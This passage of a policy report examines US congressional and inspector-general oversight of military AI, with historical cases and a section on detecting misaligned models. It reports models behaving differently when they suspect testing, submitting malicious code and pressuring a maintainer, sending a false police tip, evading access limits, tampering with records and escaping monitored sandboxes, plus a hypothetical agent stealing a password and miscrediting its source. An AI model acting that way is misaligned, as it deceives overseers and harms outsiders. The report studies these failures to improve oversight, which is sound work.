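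The House bill reflects a different view of what the military needs, with steps to train staff in AI, deploy models faster and update the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons. But it does not strengthen the requirements for human oversight of those weapons, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*). The group supports stricter rules, so it may undervalue the policy update, which could improve oversight if the Pentagon used it well.

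The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a subcommittee draft, proposed regional test centres and a central list of government, university and company facilities that could test weapons. More places to test would help an overstretched testing office, though programmes would not have to use them.

Both bills met opposition on the floor. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reports that the House rejected the rules for debating its version by 198 votes to 224 on 30 June, then passed the bill in July by 216 to 212. In the Senate, a motion to limit debate on taking up the committee's bill failed on 14 July because it fell short of the 60 votes required. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists 50 votes in favor and 46 against.

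The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's, and in November the Senate Appropriations Committee still cited the Senate bill by its bill number. The delay is not very unusual, since Congress has on average enacted the defence bill 45 days into the fiscal year, in mid-November, and finished the fiscal 2026 law in December 2025.

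Negotiators from the two chambers usually settle the final text, and they can drop anything that only one chamber passed. The rules on targeting records and incidents are at risk because the House bill has no equally strong rules on human oversight. If Congress passes nothing by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, the bills lapse and the next Congress must start again.

### Has Congress changed how the military uses AI?

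There is little public evidence that congressional oversight has changed military or intelligence AI. Apart from a few firm rules, such as the ban on DeepSeek, recent laws in this area mostly require agencies to report, evaluate or make plans. There appears to be no public case of a committee stopping or altering a particular AI system, though one might have done so in secret, perhaps by cutting a programme's funding.

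Reports can still affect behaviour. An official who must explain a waiver to four committees may decide to hold the senior review instead, and a committee that receives the yearly list of autonomous weapons can ask about any that look dangerous. But the effect depends on whether members read the reports and are willing to act. Congress is also trimming its demands. The Senate's 2027 defence bill would repeal some existing reporting requirements and end a requirement for GAO to review missile defence programmes. Some old reports are no doubt useless, and staff may write better reports if they have fewer to write.

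The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive rules that are only policy, but it could not waive the committee's rules on testing and targeting records if Congress enacted them. Officials could still comply poorly, and such failures would rarely reach the courts, but an inspector general or GAO would have a legal standard to judge them against.

How much Congress funds DOT&E will show how serious it is about the rules on testing. The Senate committee's text would give DOT&E much more work while the Pentagon wants to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. Congress can block that cut with one line in the appropriations bill.

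## Did these bodies catch earlier failures in secret programmes and automated weapons?

The public record on military AI goes back only a few years, but inspectors general, Congress and GAO have dealt with secret programmes and automated weapons for much longer. Official documents cover three cases in detail: the Patriot missile system, the National Security Agency's telephone-records programme, and the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. None involved modern AI, but in the first two, software acted faster than people could check it.

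### The Patriot's clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have shot it down did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a rounding error in the battery's computer.

When a Patriot's radar detects an object, the software predicts where the object should appear next. The radar then processes only a small area around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the object's speed and on the time, and the computer's time was slightly wrong:

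1. The computer counted time in tenths of a second. After 100 hours, the count stood at 3,600,000.
2. To convert the count into seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, as one third is in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers had room for only part of it. The stored value was too small by about 0.000000095.
3. Over 3,600,000 counts, that tiny error grew to about 0.34 seconds.
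4. A Scud travelling at 2,000 metres a second, the speed implied by GAO's figures, covers 687 metres in that time. The radar was therefore looking for the missile more than half a kilometre from where it was.

Skeel notes in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the error was proportional to the time on the clock. Two readings taken a moment apart would normally have almost the same error, so subtracting one from the other would almost cancel it. But programmers had added a more accurate conversion to some parts of the code and missed others, so the software was subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one.

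Israeli forces noticed the problem first, through data recorders they had attached to their Patriots. On 11 February the US Army's Patriot office received their data, which showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the devices could shut the system down.

Because the shift grows steadily, it reaches 50 per cent, the point at which a Patriot loses its target, after about 20 hours. Army officials did not calculate this. They assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long, because the Patriot's designers had expected it to operate for only a few hours in one place. They corrected the software and released a new version on 16 February. Five days later, they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long was too long. The battery at Dhahran ran for more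 than 100 hours. Restarting it, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, according to GAO. Army papers described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) say it arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates may be right if the tape carrying the software then took two days to reach Dhahran.

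GAO investigated only after the attack, at the request of the chairman of a House science subcommittee. Its team, which included a computer scientist, examined the Patriot's assembly-language programs and machine instructions, took part in a simulation and checked the Army's correction by repeating the key calculations. This shows a congressional auditor can understand a weapon's software in depth. But GAO's report came out eight months after the Army announced the results of its own investigation in June 1991. By then the Army had also run an endurance test to look for other problems caused by long running times.

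### Friendly fire in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on the night of 22–23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, according to The Register (2004). Three crew members died. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, found that the Patriot system had mistaken the aircraft for attacking missiles.

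The board identified three main weaknesses. The electronic system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones "performed very poorly". Patriot batteries received little information from other radars, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot also worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

That kind of automation suits a heavy missile attack, when a crew has no time to think. But in 30 days the Patriots faced only nine enemy missiles, while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile and the crew fired each time, the Patriots would shoot down about two friendly aircraft. Two of their 11 targets, or 18 per cent, would then be friendly, the same share the U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives for the real campaign. At that error rate, a test with 1,000 friendly flights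 would have had about a 95 per cent chance of showing no such error.

The identification fault was easier to spot. The board wrote that the fault had already shown up in many training exercises, and said it was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills operators needed to track aircraft.

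The board often lacked the data to establish exactly what caused each incident, although the Army's inspector general, Air Force investigators and Raytheon, the manufacturer, all briefed it. Its full report is classified. The board recommended fixing the identification system and giving operators more control. The U.S. Army (2004) reported that it was changing the Patriot's hardware, software and procedures.

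The board also judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine Iraqi missiles caused damage. A similar defensive weapon might now be exempt from the senior review under Directive 3000.09. Its safety would then depend largely on testing, and a realistic test would need many friendly aircraft.

### The NSA's alert list

In May 2006 the NSA began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk under an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a federal court that works mostly in secret. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what people said. The court let the NSA search the records for a number only if there was a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was linked to certain terrorist groups.

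The NSA also had an automated alert list. Each day, software compared incoming records with numbers that interested counterterrorism analysts and notified the analysts of any match. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) of 2 March reports that only 1,935 of the 17,835 telephone identifiers on the list on 15 January 2009, or about 11 per cent, met the legal standard. The daily comparisons had violated the court's rules since the programme began.

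NSA staff had assumed that the rule covered only "archived data", which they took to mean records already stored in the agency's analysis database. The judge wrote that this reading "strains credulity", because it would have let the NSA avoid the rule by deciding when to store a record. The government argued in its defence that a match on an unapproved number could not start a wider search of the stored records. The NSA reviewed all 275 reports it had produced from the programme and found that none came from a search starting with an unapproved number.

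The NSA had also misinformed the court. In August 2006, one of its lawyers drafted a report stating that every number on the list met the standard, and asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true". Nobody corrected the mistake, and the NSA repeated it in every later report through December 2008. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) includes a sworn declaration by the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, which states that the lawyers and the technical staff had used the same terms to mean different things, and that "no single person" had a complete technical understanding of the system.

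The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had ordered the NSA's inspector general, general counsel and compliance office to review the programme. In the court's *Order Regarding Preliminary Notice of Compliance Incident Dated January 15, 2009* (2009), the judge asked why none of them had found the violation earlier.

The inspector general's office had come close to catching the problem. In April 2006 it suggested that the court order spell out how the alert process worked, but NSA staff did not adopt the suggestion. That September it reported that the programme's controls were adequate, though it had not fully tested whether the agency was complying. It concentrated on searches of the stored records because staff had told it that the numbers on the alert list were approved.

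The September review uncovered other faults. While answering the inspectors' questions, managers discovered that the NSA was receiving some credit card numbers and names, which the court order might not have allowed. The inspectors also warned that the officials who approved searches could run them too, and recommended regularly comparing the numbers searched with those approved. That comparison would have exposed the violation if it had covered the alert list.

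Justice Department lawyers first noticed the problem on 9 January 2009, when they asked about the alert list at an NSA briefing. The department's staff had already attended at least eight oversight sessions on the programme. The lawyers checked their understanding with the NSA and notified the court within a week.

The NSA first tried to repair the list but loaded the wrong set of numbers, so it shut the process down on 24 January. On 2 March the court let the collection continue but largely barred the NSA from using the records. Analysts needed the court's permission for each search unless there was an imminent threat to someone's life. The NSA's review of the whole system had already found a second tool that used unapproved numbers, and the judge required a report on that review.

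The NSA argued that new technical safeguards made further action unnecessary, but the judge had reason to doubt them. Thirty-one analysts had searched the records with 2,373 unapproved numbers over five days in April 2008, without knowing which records they were searching. The NSA then changed its software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately, but two analysts later used 280 more unapproved numbers.

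Congressional committees received the court papers in March 2009. The public did not get them until 10 September 2013, according to the ACLU's *DOJ Release of Documents to Intelligence and Judiciary Committees* (2013). Congress ended the bulk collection by law in 2015.

### CIA detention and interrogation

In 2002 the CIA began using harsh interrogation methods on terrorism suspects in secret prisons abroad. These included waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a bound person's covered face to create the feeling of drowning.

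The first warnings came from inside the CIA. In November 2002 its head of operations told the inspector general, John Helgerson, about the programme and about a prisoner who had died. In January 2003 he told Helgerson of an allegation that officers had used unauthorised methods on another prisoner. Some employees separately told the inspector general's office that they feared human rights violations.

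Helgerson's staff interviewed more than 100 people, read thousands of documents and watched videotapes of interrogations. His review, completed in May 2004, found that interrogators had threatened a prisoner with a handgun and a power drill. They had also waterboarded prisoners differently from how the CIA had described the method to Justice Department lawyers. The CIA destroyed the tapes in 2005, so the inspectors' account is part of the remaining evidence of what was on them.

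The CIA's director, George Tenet, suspended the harsh methods in mid-2004 while the administration reviewed them, but the agency later resumed some under new legal opinions. In 2007 a later director, Michael Hayden, ordered an inquiry into the inspector general's office. President Obama ended the programme in January 2009.

Congress learned about the programme slowly because the administration had restricted most briefings to the leaders of the intelligence committees. The full Senate committee received its first briefing in September 2006, on the day President Bush announced the programme to the public. In 2009, after learning that the CIA had destroyed the tapes, the committee began its own study. Its staff examined more than six million pages of records.

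The committee published a summary in December 2014. The committee concluded that the harsh methods were not an effective way to get intelligence, and that the CIA had held at least 119 people, including 26 who did not meet the agency's own standard for detention. It also accused the CIA of repeatedly giving inaccurate information to the White House, the Justice Department, Congress and the agency's inspector general.

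In its written response, the CIA admitted that it had been unprepared to run prisons and had often failed to hold officers accountable, but it denied that it had systematically misled anyone. It maintained that prisoners subjected to the harsh methods had provided valuable intelligence, and that nobody could know whether other methods would have produced the same information. It also objected that the committee had not interviewed the officials involved, as did several Republican members.

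The lack of interviews is a weakness, because cables do not always show why officers acted as they did. The committee's staff conducted none because of a Justice Department criminal investigation, though they used records of interviews by the inspector general's office. The gap matters less for the finding about inaccurate statements, since the staff could compare what the CIA told Congress with the agency's internal records.

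The study also led to a dispute over the CIA's searches of computers used by the committee's staff. The staff had to read the records on agency computers in a CIA facility. They found an internal CIA review that, according to the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, supported some of the study's main findings. CIA officials believed the staff should not have had it, and in January 2014 they searched the part of the network set aside for the committee.

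Feinstein said the search might have violated the constitutional separation of powers. A CIA lawyer reported the committee's staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime. That July the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and that the report about the staff was based on inaccurate information. The CIA's director, John Brennan, apologised to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department charged nobody, and a board that Brennan had appointed recommended no discipline because the CIA and the committee had never clearly agreed on the rules.

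### What the cases have in common

| Case | What went wrong | Who noticed first | How long it took | Access needed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | A clock error made the radar lose a Scud | Israeli forces | Army had their data two weeks before the attack; GAO reported a year after it | Recorded performance data, then the code | Corrected software and an endurance test |
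| Patriot, 2003 | The system mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles | Training exercises had already shown the identification fault | Fault known before the war; public summary 22 months after the first shootdown | Classified briefings and engagement data | New hardware, software and procedures |
| NSA, 2006–2009 | An alert list used thousands of unapproved numbers | Justice Department lawyers | Two years and seven months | An accurate account from staff who knew the process | Court restricted searches; NSA reviewed the whole system |
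| CIA, 2002–2009 | Officers used unauthorised methods, and the agency gave inaccurate accounts of the programme | CIA managers and employees | Months to reach the inspector general; 12 years to a public Senate study | Cables, tapes and interviews | Temporary suspension in 2004; president ended the programme in 2009 |

No inspector general, congressional committee or GAO team found the main fault first in any of these cases. Users or insiders had the first evidence about the Patriot and the CIA prisons, and Justice Department lawyers found the NSA's violation by asking a basic question. Three of the four warnings went to people who could have acted on them sooner. Better channels for operators' reports might have helped more than extra inspections.

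The outside bodies were much better at establishing what had happened when someone had kept records. Israeli recorders revealed the Patriot's clock error, while a shortage of data hampered the inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns. The NSA's inspector general found that the search logs were not in a usable format. Helgerson's staff watched the CIA's tapes before the agency destroyed them.

The NSA case also shows the danger of relying on an agency's description of its own software. The inspectors could have checked the alert list without understanding every part of the system. Comparing it with the NSA's separate record of approved numbers would have shown that most of the list was missing from that record.

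Once the surveillance court knew the facts, it acted quickly, restricting the NSA's searches 46 days after the Justice Department's notice. It could do so because the NSA needed the court's permission to continue and had to renew it every few months. But the court could do little while its information was wrong, and no court has to approve the Pentagon's targeting software.

### The failures missing from the record

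These cases are well documented because something drew attention to them. Deaths prompted the inquiries into the Patriot. The government released the NSA papers after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents about the programme in 2013. A lawsuit forced the release of much of Helgerson's review.

The public record therefore omits both failures that nobody caught, which makes oversight look better than it is, and failures that testers, inspectors or committees corrected in secret, which makes it look worse. If classified programmes had 100 serious software faults in a year and only one became public, outsiders would see much the same record whether overseers had quietly fixed 90 of them or only ten. These cases therefore cannot show what share of failures overseers catch.

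Officials with access could estimate that share by having two teams examine the same software separately, as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by comparing two catches. Suppose the first team finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, with five faults on both lists. The second team has then found a quarter of the first team's faults. If it also found a quarter of all the faults, there are about 60, and the two teams have missed half of them. The true number is probably higher, because a fault that is hard for one team to see is usually hard for the other too. An agency could publish such an estimate without revealing what the software does.

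## Would these checks notice a misaligned AI system?

Comparing two teams' lists of faults works only if the software behaves the same way whoever examines it. The Patriot's clock, for example, drifted at the same rate on a test range as in Saudi Arabia, so any test that ran long enough could have found the error. A misaligned AI system could follow its instructions whenever it seemed to be under test but pursue a different goal in actual use, so two careful teams would both report no faults.

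*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls a system "scheming" if it pursues misaligned goals covertly and strategically. Misalignment is often much simpler. An agent, a model that carries out a task by issuing its own commands, may break a rule just because the rule stops it from finishing. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests new models before release, says monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. Testers can measure mistakes by comparing a model's answers with the right ones. To find unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, they have to learn what the model does when a restriction gets in its way, and whether it would do the same if it thought nobody was watching.

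### Models that suspect a test

On 2 December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's account of the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

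A model that suspects a test may not behave differently, but suppose, as a worst case, that it always behaves well when it is suspicious. If testers run 1,000 trials and the model suspects a test in 960, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Even if all 40 are clean, they are compatible with a model that misbehaves up to about 7 per cent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. With 1,000 clean trials of that kind, the limit would be about 0.3 per cent.

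It is unclear how close the real model comes to the worst case. Anthropic's automated audits, which look at the model's internal activity as well as its words, linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

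Suspecting that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI (2026) found that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A military agent with the same habit could conceivably mistake a real operation for an exercise.

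### Unintended actions on real systems

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In another incident the same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

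On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe behaviour on real websites, including some run by federal, state and local agencies. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

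On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site while generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic discovered this more than two months later, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October, 81 days after the event (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

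Anthropic could reconstruct such events because it had kept transcripts, but the relevant ones were hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. The search missed a fourth, from January, which staff found in August while gathering files for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple filter flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

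Reassuringly, Anthropic also found that in those four incidents Claude never tried to conceal evidence and never strayed from the exercise it had been given. The company thinks similar incidents are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to conduct a cyberattack. Military use may differ, since the NSA reportedly uses AI models to search for exploitable weaknesses in networks.

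Newer models are also better at avoiding detection when they try. AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitoring program checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the least protected sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alert, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so about 16 per cent of all runs ended in an unnoticed escape. The test measured ability, not inclination, because the researchers had asked for the escape and turned off the model's safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

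Reading a model's reasoning helps detect misalignment, but models now need to write less reasoning. Without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best in AISI's tests was about six minutes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. It also found that some tried to tamper with their own activity records, though their reasoning in those cases was still visible. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misconduct that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline in written reasoning will reverse by itself.

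All these events happened in tests or inside companies. There is no publicly known case of a misaligned model on an American military or intelligence network, or of a Pentagon office, inspector general or congressional committee catching or missing one. We therefore have to use these overseers' powers and habits to infer how they would perform.

### An agent on a classified network

Suppose an Army headquarters uses a general-purpose model as an agent to keep the evidence behind its target list up to date. The agent is allowed to read satellite images and old reports, but not a restricted file of informants' reports. It cannot complete the entry on a warehouse without that file, so it finds an administrator's password in an old script, opens the file, finishes the entry and cites a report it was allowed to read as the source. The officer who reads the entry finds a better summary than usual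 and has no reason to complain. But the entry now gives everyone who reads the target list details that could identify an informant.

The individual steps have precedents. Claude has worked around restrictions to reach protected data, and Anthropic has studied what it calls agentic misalignment using cases in which agents altered records and hid a code change. But it is an assumption that a model would combine these steps on a classified network.

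*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides AI oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. The American checks cover these stages unevenly, and outside the military there is little monitoring of agents while they work.

| Check | Evidence it would need | Would it receive the evidence? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Tests of how the agent handles restrictions | No, because the agent is not a weapon | Never |
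| Network security staff and the programme office | File-access logs that identify the agent, and a list of its permissions | Probably, if the agent has its own account and the logs record its commands | Within minutes if an alert works; otherwise perhaps never |
| CDAO's Responsible AI Division | A report from the headquarters | Only if someone there noticed and passed it on | After discovery |
| Inspector general | The same logs, plus the agent's transcripts | Yes, if they still exist and the defence secretary does not forbid the audit | Months or years later |
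| Congressional committees | A report from the agency, an inspector general or an employee | Only at second hand | Usually later still |

Even if the directive covered the agent, its requirement to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" would apply before fielding, when the agent might recognise the test. A tester would have to build a convincing copy of the network, leave a password within reach and see whether the agent used it. Asking the agent whether it would respect its permissions is a poor substitute, because Mythos 5's answers differed from its actions.

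The network's security staff have the best chance of noticing. They could set an alert for any use of the administrator's password from the agent's machine, which would work regardless of the agent's reasons. But if the system logs only the account name, the agent's access will look like an administrator opening a file that administrators often open. Someone also has to be monitoring the system, and some officials in GAO's survey could not confirm that anyone was doing so for their own projects.

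An inspector general could find the breach without understanding the model. The right method would be to compare users' permissions with their access forms, as the Advana auditors did. But they published their findings more than a year after collecting the forms, and at that pace the headquarters might well have replaced the model before anyone reported on it. Auditors would also need to check the logs themselves, because accepting the programme office's account of the agent's permissions would repeat the kind of mistake that hid the NSA's alert-list violations for years.

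Congress would depend on someone else to discover a misaligned system. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on the rush to adopt military AI after President Trump signed NSPM-11 (The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*). A hearing could usefully establish whether the Pentagon gives agents separate accounts and keeps their logs, but it would not reveal that one agent had opened a forbidden file. The incident repository in the Senate's defence bill would spread news of such a case to other units, but only after one unit had noticed it.

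NSPM-11's definition of an AI incident has a similar gap. It covers "performance degradation or data loss or spillage". An agent that improves its performance by breaking a rule has not degraded, so what happened at the headquarters might count as an incident only because informants' details spread. If the agent had read the file but kept the details out of its summary, officials could reasonably conclude that there was no incident.

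### The Anthropic dispute and the ban on off switches

The model's developer may be the quickest to recognise what the model is doing, because the developer has seen other copies behave the same way. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic has led the government to restrict how developers can respond.

Nguyen and Horowitz recount that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers after the company refused to drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

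Both sides had a serious argument. The Pentagon argued that the law and the chain of command decide what the armed forces may do, and that a private company should not add its own limits. A unit that relies on a model in combat also needs to know that no outsider can take it away. Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI would make possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A company also has reason to refuse even a legal use if it believes its product cannot perform it safely. Nguyen and Horowitz point out that the dispute did not settle whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should set the limits. Horowitz also questions what the country gains by depriving itself of a leading AI company's talent and technology.

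NSPM-11 settled the narrower question of who controls a model already in service. It bans vendors from disabling or materially changing a system without approval, and it requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company is able to do so or to prevent the system's use. In practice, a company cannot withdraw a deployed model from military use on its own, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. There is no public sign that Anthropic ever switched off a model the military was using, so the rule guards against a danger raised by the dispute, not one known to have occurred.

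The rule also has safety benefits. If hackers or a disgruntled employee took control of a supplier's update system, they could not use it to alter a targeting program without the Pentagon's knowledge. Testers can be more confident that the model in use is the one they examined.

NSPM-11's effect on the developer's own monitoring is less clear. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a small program that watches models during the company's tests. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets onto the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. NSPM-11 does not forbid a company from observing a model or warning the government about it. But if the company controlled such a classifier on a military network, it could end a soldier's task, which looks very much like a capability to prevent use.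 The simple solution is for the military to run the classifier and control the off switch, though NSPM-11 does not require this.

Approval rules can also delay a fix. Suppose the company learns from its commercial customers that the model searches for stored passwords, and trains a corrected version. The company needs approval to install it on the classified network, and the memorandum sets no deadline for an answer. An official might approve it within an hour, or might reasonably want to test it first while the old version continues to run.

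Classification probably restricts the developer more than the rule does. The transcripts from the headquarters contain secrets, so most of the company's staff could not read them even if the contract allowed it. A search like Anthropic's through 481 million transcripts would have to take place on the government's side, with cleared people and enough secure computers. There is no public information on how much of this work suppliers' cleared staff already do.

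The memorandum offers some ways to involve developers. It orders agencies to form partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, in which people play the attacker. It also calls for an AI test range for national-security uses, if Congress provides the money. The partnerships are mainly for protecting American models from theft and attack, so agencies would have to choose to extend the exercises to misaligned behaviour.

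### Treating the model as an insider

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the government apply to AI models the precautions it takes with staff who hold security clearances. The memorandum comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Official guidance defines an insider threat as someone using authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. The definition does not require malice, so officials can apply it to a model without first deciding whether the model has intentions.

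AI models increasingly have access to sensitive government systems and data. They run on classified networks, and GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI platform, has more than 1.3 million users. Staff can use it to build agents that work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. In research settings, models have sabotaged tasks, secretly expanded their own access, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and reported suspected wrongdoing to outsiders without telling their operators. On a classified network, such a report could leak classified information. Pistillo and colleagues add that these experiments do not prove that models will act this way once deployed.

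The gap they identify is legal and administrative. Most insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so the office that investigates a clerk who opens forbidden files may have no instructions about an agent that does so. They recommend at least three measures:

- testing each model adversarially in the setting where it will work;
- monitoring it continuously, with the ability to report and block a forbidden action;
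- adding controls that would prevent harm even if the model got past the tests and the monitors.

A full programme would also specify which behaviours disqualify a model from access, and how to contain the model, revoke its permissions and review the case. The Army headquarters, for example, would suspend the agent when it used the administrator's password and keep it suspended until a reviewer had read its transcript.

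Pistillo and colleagues overstate the similarity when they call the risks from models and people "functionally indistinguishable". Background checks look for debts, foreign contacts and past conduct, and a model has few equivalents. Fear of prison deters some people but presumably no model. But investigators can run a model through the same night a thousand times with small changes, and its transcript may contain some of its reasoning. They can also learn more from one incident, because every copy of the agent has the same training and might do the same thing, whereas one clerk stealing a password doesn't make the other clerks suspects.

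Someone in the Pentagon might object that new rules for AI insiders are unnecessary and would add paperwork to systems that already have several layers of protection. The government already monitors user activity on all its classified networks. NSPM-11 requires testing, and Nguyen and Horowitz interpret its standard to mean a system that is tested, monitored while it runs and "severable the moment it goes wrong". A commander is also accountable for whatever the unit's software does.

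Much of this objection is right. A well-kept network would not have left the password in a script, and without it the agent would have encountered a locked file. Ordinary access controls work without predicting a model's goals, so they may well prevent more harm than any test of its alignment. Investigators also reconstructed all the published incidents from transcripts, so understanding them required no new kind of evidence.

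The objection is weaker on detection. Activity monitoring looks for unusual behaviour by people, but an agent that opens 5,000 files overnight may just be doing its job. Testing loses some of its value when the model picks up signs that it is being tested. The chain of command determines who must answer for a breach and who can cut off the agent, but the commander can act only after learning of the breach. Human insiders have also evaded these protections, a few for decades.

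The Pentagon could measure whether existing monitoring is sufficient before a real case occurs. Without warning the security staff, a red team could instruct an AI agent to exceed its permissions on a realistic copy of a classified network, then record how many attempts the staff noticed and how long they took. It would matter much less if the agent knew it was being tested, because the exercise examines the people and programs monitoring it. AISI has already run a version of this exercise in simulation, and an inspector general could ask for the results.

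## Would a permanent expert body do better?

An exercise like that is most useful if the same people repeat it as the models change. Inspectors general and committee staff move from subject to subject, but a standing body with security clearances and its own engineers could follow one system for years. The United States has a small body roughly like this for counterterrorism, and several allies have stronger ones for their intelligence services.

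### The board that lost its quorum

Congress gave the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) its present form in 2007 to protect privacy and civil liberties in counterterrorism programmes. The board has five seats with six-year terms, and no more than three members may come from one party. Its remit covers military and civilian programmes but not covert operations, according to Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*.

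The board may read all relevant agency records, including classified ones, and may question any executive-branch official (PCLOB's *History and Mission*). To get documents from a company, a majority of the members must ask the attorney general to issue a subpoena. The board can recommend that an agency end a programme but cannot order it to.

The board's recommendations have sometimes mattered. In January 2014 a majority of its members concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records lacked a sound legal basis and should stop, and Congress ended it the next year. But the board began that review only after Edward Snowden's leaks. It had no members in 2008, the last full year in which the NSA's alert list violated the surveillance court's rules. Years later, FAS, a science policy group, wrote that two nominees were still waiting for Senate confirmation and would not have made a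 quorum even if confirmed. The board lost its quorum again in 2017, after its members hurried to finish several classified reports, including one on the CIA (The Intercept, *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal*, 2017).

PCLOB most recently lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democratic members. That left one member, Republican Beth Williams, on a board that needs three to conduct business. Staff can still publish reports under PCLOB's *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024), a policy the full board adopted three months before the removals. Williams said in a February 2025 speech that they can do so as long as one member remains.

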